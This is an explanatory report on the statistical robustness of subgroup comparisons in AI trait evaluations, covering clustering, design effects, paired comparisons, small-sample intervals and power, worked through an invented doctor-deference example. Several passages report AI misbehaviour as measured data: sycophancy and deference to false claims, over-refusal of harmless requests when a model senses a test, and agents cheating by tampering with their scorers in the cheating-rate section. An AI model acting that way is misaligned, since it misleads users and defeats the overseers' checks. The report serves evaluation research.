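# Statistical robustness of subgroup comparisons in AI model evaluations

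## What does it mean that two models differ on one group of prompts?

To evaluate a language model, researchers give it a set of prompts and score its responses. Some evaluations measure an ability, such as solving algebra problems, and others measure a tendency, such as how often the model flatters the user, refuses a request or defers to authority. Researchers who measure a tendency in two models usually compare them on particular groups of prompts as well as overall, which is called a subgroup comparison. They may report that the models differ on prompts in Hindi, on questions about relationships, or when the user claims to be a doctor. The statistical robustness of a subgroup comparison is the degree to which researchers would get the same finding if they repeated the test with new prompts, new responses or an equally reasonable analysis.

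Customers use these comparisons to choose between models, and developers use them to decide what to train and to guess whether the training worked. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's Claude models, found sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) in 9% of conversations that sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The company wrote new training material for that topic, and its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the drop the new material caused, because so much else changes between two models.

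Subgroup comparisons also help people judge whether a model is fair. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told four models that they were taking a safety test. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in five Indian languages, but by only 1.1 percentage points in English. If that pattern is real, when a model becomes more cautious, the extra refusals mostly affect people who don't write in English.

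### The parts of an evaluation

In a trait evaluation, a model, meaning one fixed version of a system with fixed settings, receives a text prompt and produces an answer. Language models pick each word at random, with some words more likely than others, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, and any one answer is a sample from the many the model might have given. Setting the "temperature" to zero reduces this variation by making the model always take the most likely word. But NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on measuring AI, warns that answers still vary at that setting, for instance because of how a provider's servers batch requests.

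A scorer then gives each answer a trait score, a number for how much the answer shows the trait. In the simplest case, the score is 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The scorer can be a person or a simple rule, but is often a second language model following written instructions.

A trait score describes a model's responses, and a word like "defers" should be read only as a description of them. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach. They counted as a "value" any normative consideration that appeared to influence a model's response to a subjective question, and used a language model to identify these in about 308,000 conversations. They judged values from patterns in the responses and made no claim about what the model is like inside.

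Scorers make mistakes, and they may make more of them on some groups of prompts than on others. Garg and colleagues hid the model, the language and the test notice from their scorer, then asked native speakers to check 320 of its labels in each Indian language. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four of the languages, but only 0.56 in Telugu. If a scorer mislabels Telugu answers at random, and equally often for two models, the measured gap between the models in Telugu tends to be smaller than the real one. A reader could easily conclude that the models behave more alike in that language.

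Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts the parts together in one line. The score on prompt *i* is

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the average score the model would get on that prompt over endless repeated answers, and ε_i is the luck of the particular answer it gave. Miller also treats the prompts themselves as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of prompts that the evaluators could have used. So chance gets in twice, once through the choice of prompts and once through the sampling of answers.

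### How evaluators group prompts

A prompt group is a subset of the prompts that share some feature. The most familiar feature is topic. Anthropic's guidance study sorted conversations into nine topics, and spirituality had the highest sycophancy rate, at 38%. But topics can also differ in how often users push back. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% across the other topics, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Differences in sycophancy between topics may therefore be partly due to differences in pushback.

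Evaluators have more control when they can put the same requests into every group. Garg and colleagues translated 199 harmful requests into each of the five Indian languages and ran every version under five cues, which are wordings that signal something to the model. The cues ranged from a plain introduction to a notice that a red team would score the conversation as a safety test. Because every group contains the same requests, no group can look worse merely because its requests were more harmful. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* lacked this matching because it drew on real conversations, in which speakers of 20 languages ask for different things. Evaluators can also vary the setting, as Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) did in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, where models faced the same choices while writing a news article or a Reddit post.

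Groups defined by the model's own behavior are the hardest to compare. Huang and colleagues sorted conversations by whether Claude supported, reframed or resisted the user's values (it resisted strongly in 3.0% of them). Other researchers separate the answers in which a model says that someone seems to be testing it. These groups depend on the models' answers, so they will contain different prompts for different models. If model A mentions being tested in 30 answers and model B in 12, comparing those answers compares the models on different sets of prompts.

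It is also unclear whether the remark affects the model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. One team found that voicing the suspicion has little causal effect on how open-weight reasoning models behave, while another found that it raises refusal rates in Kimi K2.5.

A milder, less obvious version of the problem arises when evaluators choose prompts because earlier models did badly on them. Anthropic, for example, tested Opus 4.7 on real conversations in which earlier Claude models had behaved sycophantically. This makes the test demanding, but it also biases the comparison against the models that produced those conversations.

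### One announcement, three claims

From here on, this report uses an invented example. Models A and B each answer the same 200 prompts once. The trait is deference to the user, and each answer either shows it or does not. In 20 of the prompts, the user says they are a doctor.

| Prompt group | Prompts | A shows the trait | B shows the trait | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User is a doctor | 20 | 14 (70%) | 7 (35%) | 35 points |
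| All others | 180 | 90 (50%) | 81 (45%) | 5 points |
| Overall | 200 | 104 (52%) | 88 (44%) | 8 points |

The evaluators announce that "A defers to doctors more than B."

The comparison involves three separate claims: the models differ by 8 points overall, they differ by 35 points on doctor prompts, and that 35-point difference is 30 points larger than the 5-point difference on the other prompts. Statisticians call this 30-point difference between differences an interaction. Medical researchers make the same distinctions when they ask whether a drug works, whether it works in patients under 50, and whether it works better in patients under 50 than in older ones. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, teach that the last question needs its own statistical test.

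The 35-point gap alone doesn't imply an interaction, meaning that something about doctors brings out deference in A, although most people would read the announcement that way. If A had scored 35 points higher than B on every kind of prompt, the gap would have nothing to do with doctors, but "A defers to doctors more than B" would still be true.

Comparing each model's rates across the two groups of users gives the same 30 points. A shows the trait 20 points more often with doctors than with everyone else (70% against 50%), and B shows it 10 points less often (35% against 45%). The difference between +20 and −10 is again 30. So the interaction measures both how much more the models differ when the user is a doctor and how much more A's behavior shifts toward deference than B's.

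Of the three gaps, only the overall gap depends on the mix of prompts. It is the average of the two group gaps, weighted by each group's share of the prompts, so it is 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 5 = 8 points. If the evaluators had written 100 doctor prompts and 100 others, and the models had behaved the same way, the overall gap would have been 20 points.

The gap between two models also varies by group in real results. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 medical questions. In one part of the experiment, after a model answered correctly, a "user" posing as a layperson, nurse, medical student or physician challenged the answer with a false claim. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B gave in to 9.8% of the challenges from laypeople and 20.8% of those from physicians. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 7.2% and 10.6%. The gap between the two models is under 3 percentage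 points with laypeople, about 10 with physicians, and just under 5 across all four roles. Each of these is a fair answer to how much more DeepSeek's model gives in.

They could also disagree about which model "defers more to physicians" because they measure the increase differently. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, another of the five, went from 0.9% with laypeople to 5.1% with physicians. That increase is much smaller than DeepSeek's in percentage points but much larger as a multiple (nearly sixfold, against roughly double), and the data don't determine which measure to use.

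### The vocabulary of chance

All the counts in the table are correct. On these 20 prompts, on this occasion, A deferred 14 times and B deferred 7 times. The evaluators' claim about "doctors" is less certain, because doctors in general will send prompts that nobody tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for tests of ability. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

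The **standard error** measures that uncertainty as the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For yes-or-no scores, Miller gives the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. For A's overall rate, this is √(0.52 × 0.48/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A different random draw of 200 prompts would typically have moved A's 52% up or down by about that much.

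A **confidence interval** is a range around an estimate, calculated from its standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so for A's overall rate it runs from about 45% to 59%. If evaluators kept drawing new prompts and computing new intervals, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this doesn't give a particular interval a 95% probability of containing the true rate.

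The **p-value** is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference and all the test's other assumptions held. Suppose a comparison of two models gives p = 0.03. If the models had the same tendency, about 3 in 100 repetitions would produce a gap at least that large. Because the calculation assumes that the models are the same, it can't give the probability that they are, although people often read p = 0.03 as a 3% chance of that. One of the test's other assumptions, as Greenland and colleagues point out, is that nobody chose to present this result because its p-value was small.

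By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is at or below 0.05. A **false positive** is a significant result when no true difference exists. If there is no true difference, a single test that meets its assumptions will produce a false positive about 5% of the time. A **false negative** is a non-significant result when a true difference exists. **Statistical power** is the probability of avoiding a false negative for a difference of a given size, and it depends heavily on the number of prompts.

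Even with good statistical power, results are easy to misinterpret. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies test for the same real effect, each with 80% power, both will detect it at best 64% of the time. In 32% of cases one will detect it and the other will not, and readers are then likely to think that the studies conflict.

### What the claim about doctors has to survive

Before anyone repeats that A defers to doctors more than B, the claim faces a series of questions.

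- Are the 20 doctor prompts really 20 separate pieces of evidence, or did somebody write five questions and reword each of them four times?
- Could two models with the same tendency produce a split as wide as 14 to 7 by luck? And if the gap is real, how far from 35 points might it be?
- Is the 35-point gap on doctor prompts larger than the 5-point gap on the others by more than chance would explain?
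- How many other professions, traits and pairs of models did the evaluators look at, and did they settle on doctors before or after they saw the results?
- If the p-value comes out just under 0.05, would another defensible test have put it just over?
- The doctor prompts may be longer than the others, or more medical. Would adjusting for that bring the estimate closer to the truth, or push it further away?
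- Is A reacting to the user's being a doctor, or to the particular words in which these prompts say so? Would "I've just come off a night shift on the cardiology ward" have the same effect?
- Is going along with a doctor always deference? Doctors are more often right about medicine than other users are, and a scorer that counts every agreement would mark A down for agreeing with a correct statement.

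## How many independent observations does a group of prompts hold?

Suppose the evaluators had written just one doctor prompt, in which a cardiologist asks model A to confirm a mistaken drug dose. They send it 50 times, and A defers in 45 of the answers. The standard error of the 90% rate is only about 4 points, so this is good evidence about that prompt. But the 50 answers amount to only one observation of doctor prompts in general, so they are very weak evidence about how A responds to doctors. A might defer to a surgeon asking about a tax return in 20% of answers or in none, and another 500 answers to the cardiologist wouldn't help the evaluators guess which.

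### Why repeated answers stop helping

In Miller's equation, a score is the model's long-run average on a prompt plus the luck of one answer. The luck averages out to zero on every prompt, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard error of an average is the square root of its variance.) If the evaluators write *n* prompts, sample *K* answers to each and average all the scores, the variance of that average is

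(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x), the between-prompt variance, measures how much long-run average scores differ between prompts. E[σ²], the within-prompt variance, measures how much scores differ among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Adding prompts reduces the contribution of both to the variance of the group's mean score. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the within-prompt contribution, and once that is much smaller than the between-prompt contribution, more answers barely make the mean more precise.

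Miller considers a case with yes-or-no scores in which the prompts' long-run rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-prompt variance is then 1/12 and the within-prompt variance 1/6. Taking two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance of the average by a third, taking four cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

The same result has a more convenient form. Let *r* be the between-prompt share of the total variance, which is also the correlation between two answers to the same prompt (the intraclass correlation). If the total variance is V, the two parts are rV and (1 − r)V. Putting these into the formula shows that *m* answers to each prompt give an average whose variance exceeds that of equally many independent answers by a factor of

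1 + (m − 1)r

Statisticians call this factor the **design effect**. When r is 0, all prompts have the same long-run rate, and every answer counts as an independent observation. When r is 1, the model always answers a given prompt the same way, so repeating it adds no information.

Suppose the evaluators sample each of their 20 doctor prompts 50 times, A's rate stays at 70%, and r is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to 1,000/25.5 ≈ 39 independent answers.

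| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error of A's 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10.2 points |
| 2 | 40 | 27 | 8.9 points |
| 5 | 100 | 33 | 7.9 points |
| 10 | 200 | 36 | 7.6 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 39 | 7.3 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 40 | 7.2 points |

The evaluators would get an equally precise estimate from 39 different doctor prompts, each answered once. If they treated the 1,000 answers as independent, they would report a standard error of 1.4 points, a fifth of the correct figure.

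A few repeats are still worthwhile when prompts are hard to produce, and they let evaluators estimate r, which requires more than one answer per prompt. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without first reasoning in text, Miller recommends using the probability the model assigns to the relevant option as the score, which removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove within-prompt variance. If a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero turns every chance above 50% into 100% and every chance below 50% into 0%. The within-prompt variance disappears, but the between-prompt variance, which resampling can't reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The change can also shift the average score, so evaluators end up measuring a differently configured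 model.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago, with words in place of prompts and participants in place of repeated answers. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. Two experimenters study a task that people do equally well with nouns and with verbs. One expects nouns to be easier, and the other expects verbs to be. Each picks a list of nouns and a list of verbs at random and tests many participants on them. Some lists happen to be easier than others, so both experimenters can get a statistically significant result in the direction they expected. Recruiting more participants makes these false findings more likely, because the experimenters then measure the accidental difference between the lists more precisely.

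Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A fixed effect is one the analyst assumes is the same wherever the claim applies, while a random effect varies, so the study has only a sample of it. The experimenters treated their words as fixed but made claims about all nouns and verbs. In 2012, Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to social psychology, proposing that researchers treat the stimuli they show participants as a random sample, just as they treat the participants.

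Ball and colleagues tested how far the fallacy affects language models by asking GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list. They ran 500 trials per condition, each with a freshly generated list. With 20-item lists of mangoes and peaches, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time. Putting the list before the question raised accuracy to 76.2%. Keeping the original wording but replacing the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. The usual 95% interval for 500 trials extends about 4 points either side of 48.2%. It accounts for random variation in the lists, but not for the choice of wording or of words to count, which the experimenters held fixed within each condition. GPT-4 is now an old model, but any interval computed this way leaves out the same variation.

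In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much each source contributes to the variance in newer models. They gave each of 12 models 10 versions of a prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt. They scored each answer for originality and for fluency, the number of ideas it contained, then fitted a statistical model that splits the variance into four sources.

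| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Which prompt it received | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For any one model, the between-prompt variance is the sum of the second and third rows, so r averages about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for fluency. By the design effect, the 1,000 answers from each model are equivalent to about 12 independent answers for originality and 32 for fluency. The right number of repeats therefore depends on the trait, and evaluators can't reuse one trait's r for another.

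These shares also depend on which prompts the researchers chose. Some of the ten were meant to change the output, such as by asking the model to adopt a creative persona, while others only reordered the request or added typing errors. Ten near-copies of one prompt would have given a smaller prompt share. Every prompt was about a plastic bottle, so the study can't be used to estimate how much originality would vary between bottles, bricks and paper clips.

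The mistake is common enough that *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, lists it in a table of threats to validity. Lin's example is a researcher who collects 1,000 answers from one model and analyzes them as if they came from 1,000 independent participants.

### Prompts that come in clusters

Prompts can also depend on one another. Evaluators often write several questions about one passage, translate one question into many languages or reword one request several times. Each set is a cluster, and a model that does unusually well on one prompt in it will probably do well on the others.

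Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (s_i,c − s̄)(s_j,c − s̄) )

Here s_i,c is the score on prompt *i* in cluster *c*, and s̄ is the average of all *n* scores. Within each cluster, the formula multiplies each prompt's distance from the average by itself and by every other prompt's distance. The products of a distance with itself add up to the ordinary standard error. The other products are positive when two prompts fall on the same side of the average, so the standard error grows if prompts in a cluster tend to have similar scores. If their scores are unrelated, these products roughly cancel.

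Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
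| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The square of each ratio is the design effect. DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 give about as much as 700. Clustering reduces RACE-H's effective sample size much less, even though its questions also share passages, so evaluators have to measure the effect of clustering rather than guess it from the layout of the test.

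When an evaluator pools several languages into one subgroup, translations of the same prompt form clusters. The five Indian languages that Garg and colleagues tested, for example, have 995 harmful prompts in total but only 199 separate requests. An evaluator who looks at MGSM in Swahili alone avoids this clustering, because the 250 problems are all separate.

The doctor prompts might have the same weakness. If they are five questions, each worded four ways, and answers to different wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The 20 prompts then give as much information as eight independent ones, and the standard error of A's 70% rises from about 10 points to 16.

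When evaluators sample 50 answers to each of four rewordings of each of five questions, the answers are clustered by rewording and the rewordings by question, so the evaluators have to decide which level to cluster on. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the evaluators drew independently. In this example that unit is the question, so there are five clusters.

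Five clusters are too few for Miller's formula to be reliable. If all the scores belong to one cluster, their distances from the average must add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero. Sampling the cardiologist prompt 50 times would therefore appear to give a perfectly certain result about doctors. With a handful of clusters, the error is less extreme, but the standard error is still usually too small. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses in such cases. Lin also asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation, which would let readers do the calculations above themselves.

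### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Clustering usually makes an estimate less certain than it looks. Pairing usually does the opposite. When two models answer the same prompts, a prompt that invites deference tends to raise both scores, and this shared effect cancels when the evaluators subtract one score from the other. The standard error of the gap is

SE_gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × Corr(s_A, s_B) )

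where the last term is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. Evaluators can get the same result by computing the difference on each prompt and taking the standard error of those differences. If the prompts come in clusters, they apply the clustered formula to the differences.

If A's and B's scores on the 20 doctor prompts are uncorrelated, the 35-point gap has a standard error of about 15 points. If B deferred only on prompts where A also deferred, the correlation is about 0.48 and the standard error falls to about 11 points. If the two models mostly deferred on different prompts, the standard error could be as high as 20 points. A's count of 14 and B's count of 7 are the same in all three cases, so when evaluators publish only the two rates, readers can't tell which standard error applies to the gap.

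Anthropic reports that leading models' scores on popular tests correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. For two models with equal standard errors, pairing reduces the variance of the gap by a proportion equal to the correlation, which is equivalent to using 1.4 to 3.3 times as many prompts. These figures come mostly from tests of ability, where hard questions are hard for all models. Correlations may be different on tests of tendencies. The variance shares that Haase and colleagues found imply an average correlation of about 0.62 between two models' originality scores, but only 0.09 for fluency, where pairing would hardly help.

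Pairing can't remove the variance that comes from particular prompts suiting particular models. If model A defers mainly to cardiologists and model B mainly to surgeons, the gap between them depends on how many of each the evaluators happened to include. Only more prompts will reduce that uncertainty.

### When only the listed prompts matter

One could object that this assumes a wider population of prompts, which the evaluators may not care about. A hospital might put the same 20 prompts to a model every day, or a regulator might require a model to pass a particular exam. Neither is generalizing to other prompts, so the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty.

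The objection is correct for such evaluations. The between-prompt variance drops out of the formula, leaving E[σ²]/(nK), which evaluators can make as small as they like by sampling more answers to each prompt. With 50 answers to each doctor prompt and r = 0.5, the standard error of A's 70% is about 1 point for these 20 prompts, compared with 7.3 points for doctor prompts in general.

NIST calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, lets evaluators choose between them according to their goal, but asks them to state the choice explicitly. It also points out that the common method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, suits only generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the method gives intervals that are too wide.

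To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, NIST uses a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that combines fixed and random effects. In its simplest form, the analyst writes the chance *p* that language model *m* answers question *i* correctly as

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability_m − difficulty_i

and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, whose width the analyst estimates from the data. Averaging *p* over the listed questions gives benchmark accuracy. Averaging it over the whole bell curve, including difficulties that no listed question happens to have, gives generalized accuracy. Hierarchical Bayesian models build on the same idea.

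NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simpler methods, with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that a bell curve fits. Analysts can partly check these assumptions against the data.

The method also separates variance between questions from variance across repeated answers to the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered the same question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has more reason to favor new questions over repeats for the table problems than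 for the logic task.

The objection doesn't apply to most trait evaluations, because they are meant to support claims about doctors, Hindi speakers or relationship advice in general. Evaluators can check this by asking whether they would still stand by their claim if a colleague replaced their prompts with 20 others of the same kind. If they would, their claim is about the wider population and requires the larger standard error.

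Even that standard error may be too small, because evaluators rarely draw prompts at random from Miller's hypothetical wider population. They write the prompts themselves or have a language model write them. If one author writes every doctor prompt while picturing the same confident hospital consultant, the prompts will resemble one another more than real doctors' messages do. The measured between-prompt variance will then be too low, and no formula can correct for the missing variety.

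### A cheating rate from 25 scenarios

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%.

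With equal numbers of runs per scenario, each of the 25 scenarios makes up 4% of the average. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, as would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first model has a specific fault that its developer could look for and that most users would never encounter, while the second might occasionally cheat any user. More runs of the same 25 scenarios would quickly distinguish the two models, but they wouldn't show how common the first model's bad scenario is in real work, because the test contains only one example of it.

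Gray Swan interprets the scores as evidence about ordinary work. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company argues that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions." The 25 scenarios are therefore a sample from a wider population, and observations should be counted by scenario. If scenarios in the same environment tend to produce the same behavior, the number of independent observations falls further, toward 11.

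Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and its meaning depends on how Gray Swan computed it. If the company treated every run as independent, the interval would be the same whether the cheating came from one scenario or from all of them. If it instead repeatedly redrew 25 scenarios from the original set, allowing repeats, any given scenario would be missing from about 36% of the redraws. If all the cheating had come from one scenario, those redraws would show no cheating, and the interval would start at zero. A lower limit of 1.2% would therefore mean that the cheating came from more than one scenario.

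The larger differences on the tracker don't depend on this. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. Each scenario is worth at most 4 points, so those models must have cheated in at least 13 and 16 of the 25 scenarios, respectively. The gap between Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%, and the two Claude models is smaller, at about the weight of one scenario.

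## How much can ten or thirty prompts show?

Even when every prompt in a group is an independent observation, the group may be small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics with about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems. Such questions are expensive because experts have to write and check them, so the most specialized evaluations tend to have the smallest groups.

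### Why the usual interval fails

The "CLT" in that title is the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve, and the usual 95% interval relies on that. With few yes-or-no scores, the bell curve fits poorly, especially if the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. Evaluators also have to compute the standard error from the observed rate, so an unlucky sample distorts the interval's width as well as its center.

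Suppose model A's true rate of deference to doctors is 95%. A will then defer on all 20 prompts about 36% of the time (0.95^20). When it does, the observed rate is 100% and the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true rate. Over all possible results, the interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time. If A's true rate were 50%, it would contain the true rate 96% of the time. The interval's reliability therefore depends on the rate that the evaluators are trying to estimate.

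Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sample sizes. With 100 prompts, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The same set-up implies coverage of about 87% with 30 prompts, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3. Most of the shortfall at 10 prompts comes from results in which all 10 outcomes are the same. If all true rates are equally likely, so are all counts from 0 to 10, and 2 of those 11 counts produce a zero-width interval that is bound to miss the true rate.

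The bootstrap, a popular alternative that redraws from the observed answers, allowing repeats, fails in the same way because redrawing from 20 identical answers always gives 20 identical answers.

### Intervals that hold up better

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single model's rate. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but doesn't rely on the standard error at the observed rate. It includes every possible true rate θ for which the observed rate p would be an unsurprising result:

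|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Solving this for θ, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

The other replacement, the Beta-Bernoulli method, is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which states how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. Here the prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the model shows the trait in *s* of *n* answers, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), a standard curve on the range from 0 to 1. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior.

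| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Beta-Bernoulli interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 14 of 20 | 50% to 90% | 48% to 85% | 48% to 85% |
| B: 7 of 20 | 14% to 56% | 18% to 57% | 18% to 57% |
| Unanimous: 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

For the doctor prompts, the choice of method makes little difference because, with only 20 answers, all the methods give intervals around 40 points wide. The choice matters a great deal for unanimous results, which are common when models have strong tendencies. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), models answered one scenario 30 times under each of several conditions, and in many cases all 30 answers agreed. The Wilson interval for those results runs from 88.6% to 100%. This interval applies only to that scenario, as the paper states.

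Wilson intervals can also be too narrow. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that their coverage is usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but drops to 89% when there are 11 observations and the true rate is 95%.

Intervals are harder to get right when comparing two models or when questions come in clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated both situations, comparing models on the same questions and on separate ones. With small samples, the normal interval was too narrow in every case, and the clustered standard error didn't fix it. Bayesian intervals did much better, but the main simulations favored them by generating data from the same statistical model that the intervals assumed. When the data were generated differently, some Bayesian intervals were too wide, but they generally still covered the true value at least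 as often as the normal ones.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 prompts. The results support using the Wilson interval for a single rate and, like Bowyer's, avoiding the bootstrap. But for comparing two models on the same prompts, a simpler method from Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer's Bayesian method. It adds one imaginary prompt on which only model A shows the trait and one on which only model B does, then computes the normal paired interval.

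For the doctor prompts, the Bonett–Price method gives an interval of 9 to 55 points for the gap if B deferred only where A also did, and about 3 to 61 if their scores are unrelated. If they mostly deferred on different prompts, the interval could run from −7 to 70, and even the direction of the gap would be uncertain.

Researchers disagree about the smallest sample worth analyzing. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 prompts, while *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for as few as three runs. Both positions are reasonable. If a model succeeds in three out of three runs, the Wilson interval is 44% to 100%, which reflects the uncertainty but rules out very little.

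### What a small group can detect

Before running a test, evaluators can calculate the smallest true gap it would probably detect. For two models on separate prompts, a test at the 5% level has 80% power when the gap is about

2.8 × √( (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n )

where *n* is the number of prompts per model. The 2.8 is the sum of two numbers. The estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true gap has to be another 0.84 beyond that for four estimates in five to clear the bar. The table uses the largest possible value of p(1 − p), which is 0.25.

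| Prompts per model | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 63 points |
| 20 | 44 points |
| 30 | 36 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 390 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |

Exact calculations would move the figures for the smallest groups by a few points, depending on the models' rates and the choice of test, but halving the detectable gap would still take four times as many prompts. If both models answer the same prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the number of prompts needed to detect a 10-point gap falls from about 390 to about 195, which is still nearly ten times as many as the evaluators have.

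In the doctor group, the test could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as one model deferring to doctors 70% of the time and the other 26%. It would miss a true gap of 10 points about nine times in ten. A non-significant result from 20 prompts is therefore almost no evidence that two models behave alike.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on testing which brands language models recommend, calculated the statistical power of earlier published audits that had repeated each query five times. Comparisons of single conditions had power of only 0.15 to 0.23 for large effects, so they would have missed most effects of that size. The paper adds that low power doesn't show that those studies' findings are wrong.

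### Why significant results from weak tests exaggerate

A significant result from a small sample is more likely to be an overestimate than one from a large sample, even though it can seem more impressive for having stood out from so much noise.

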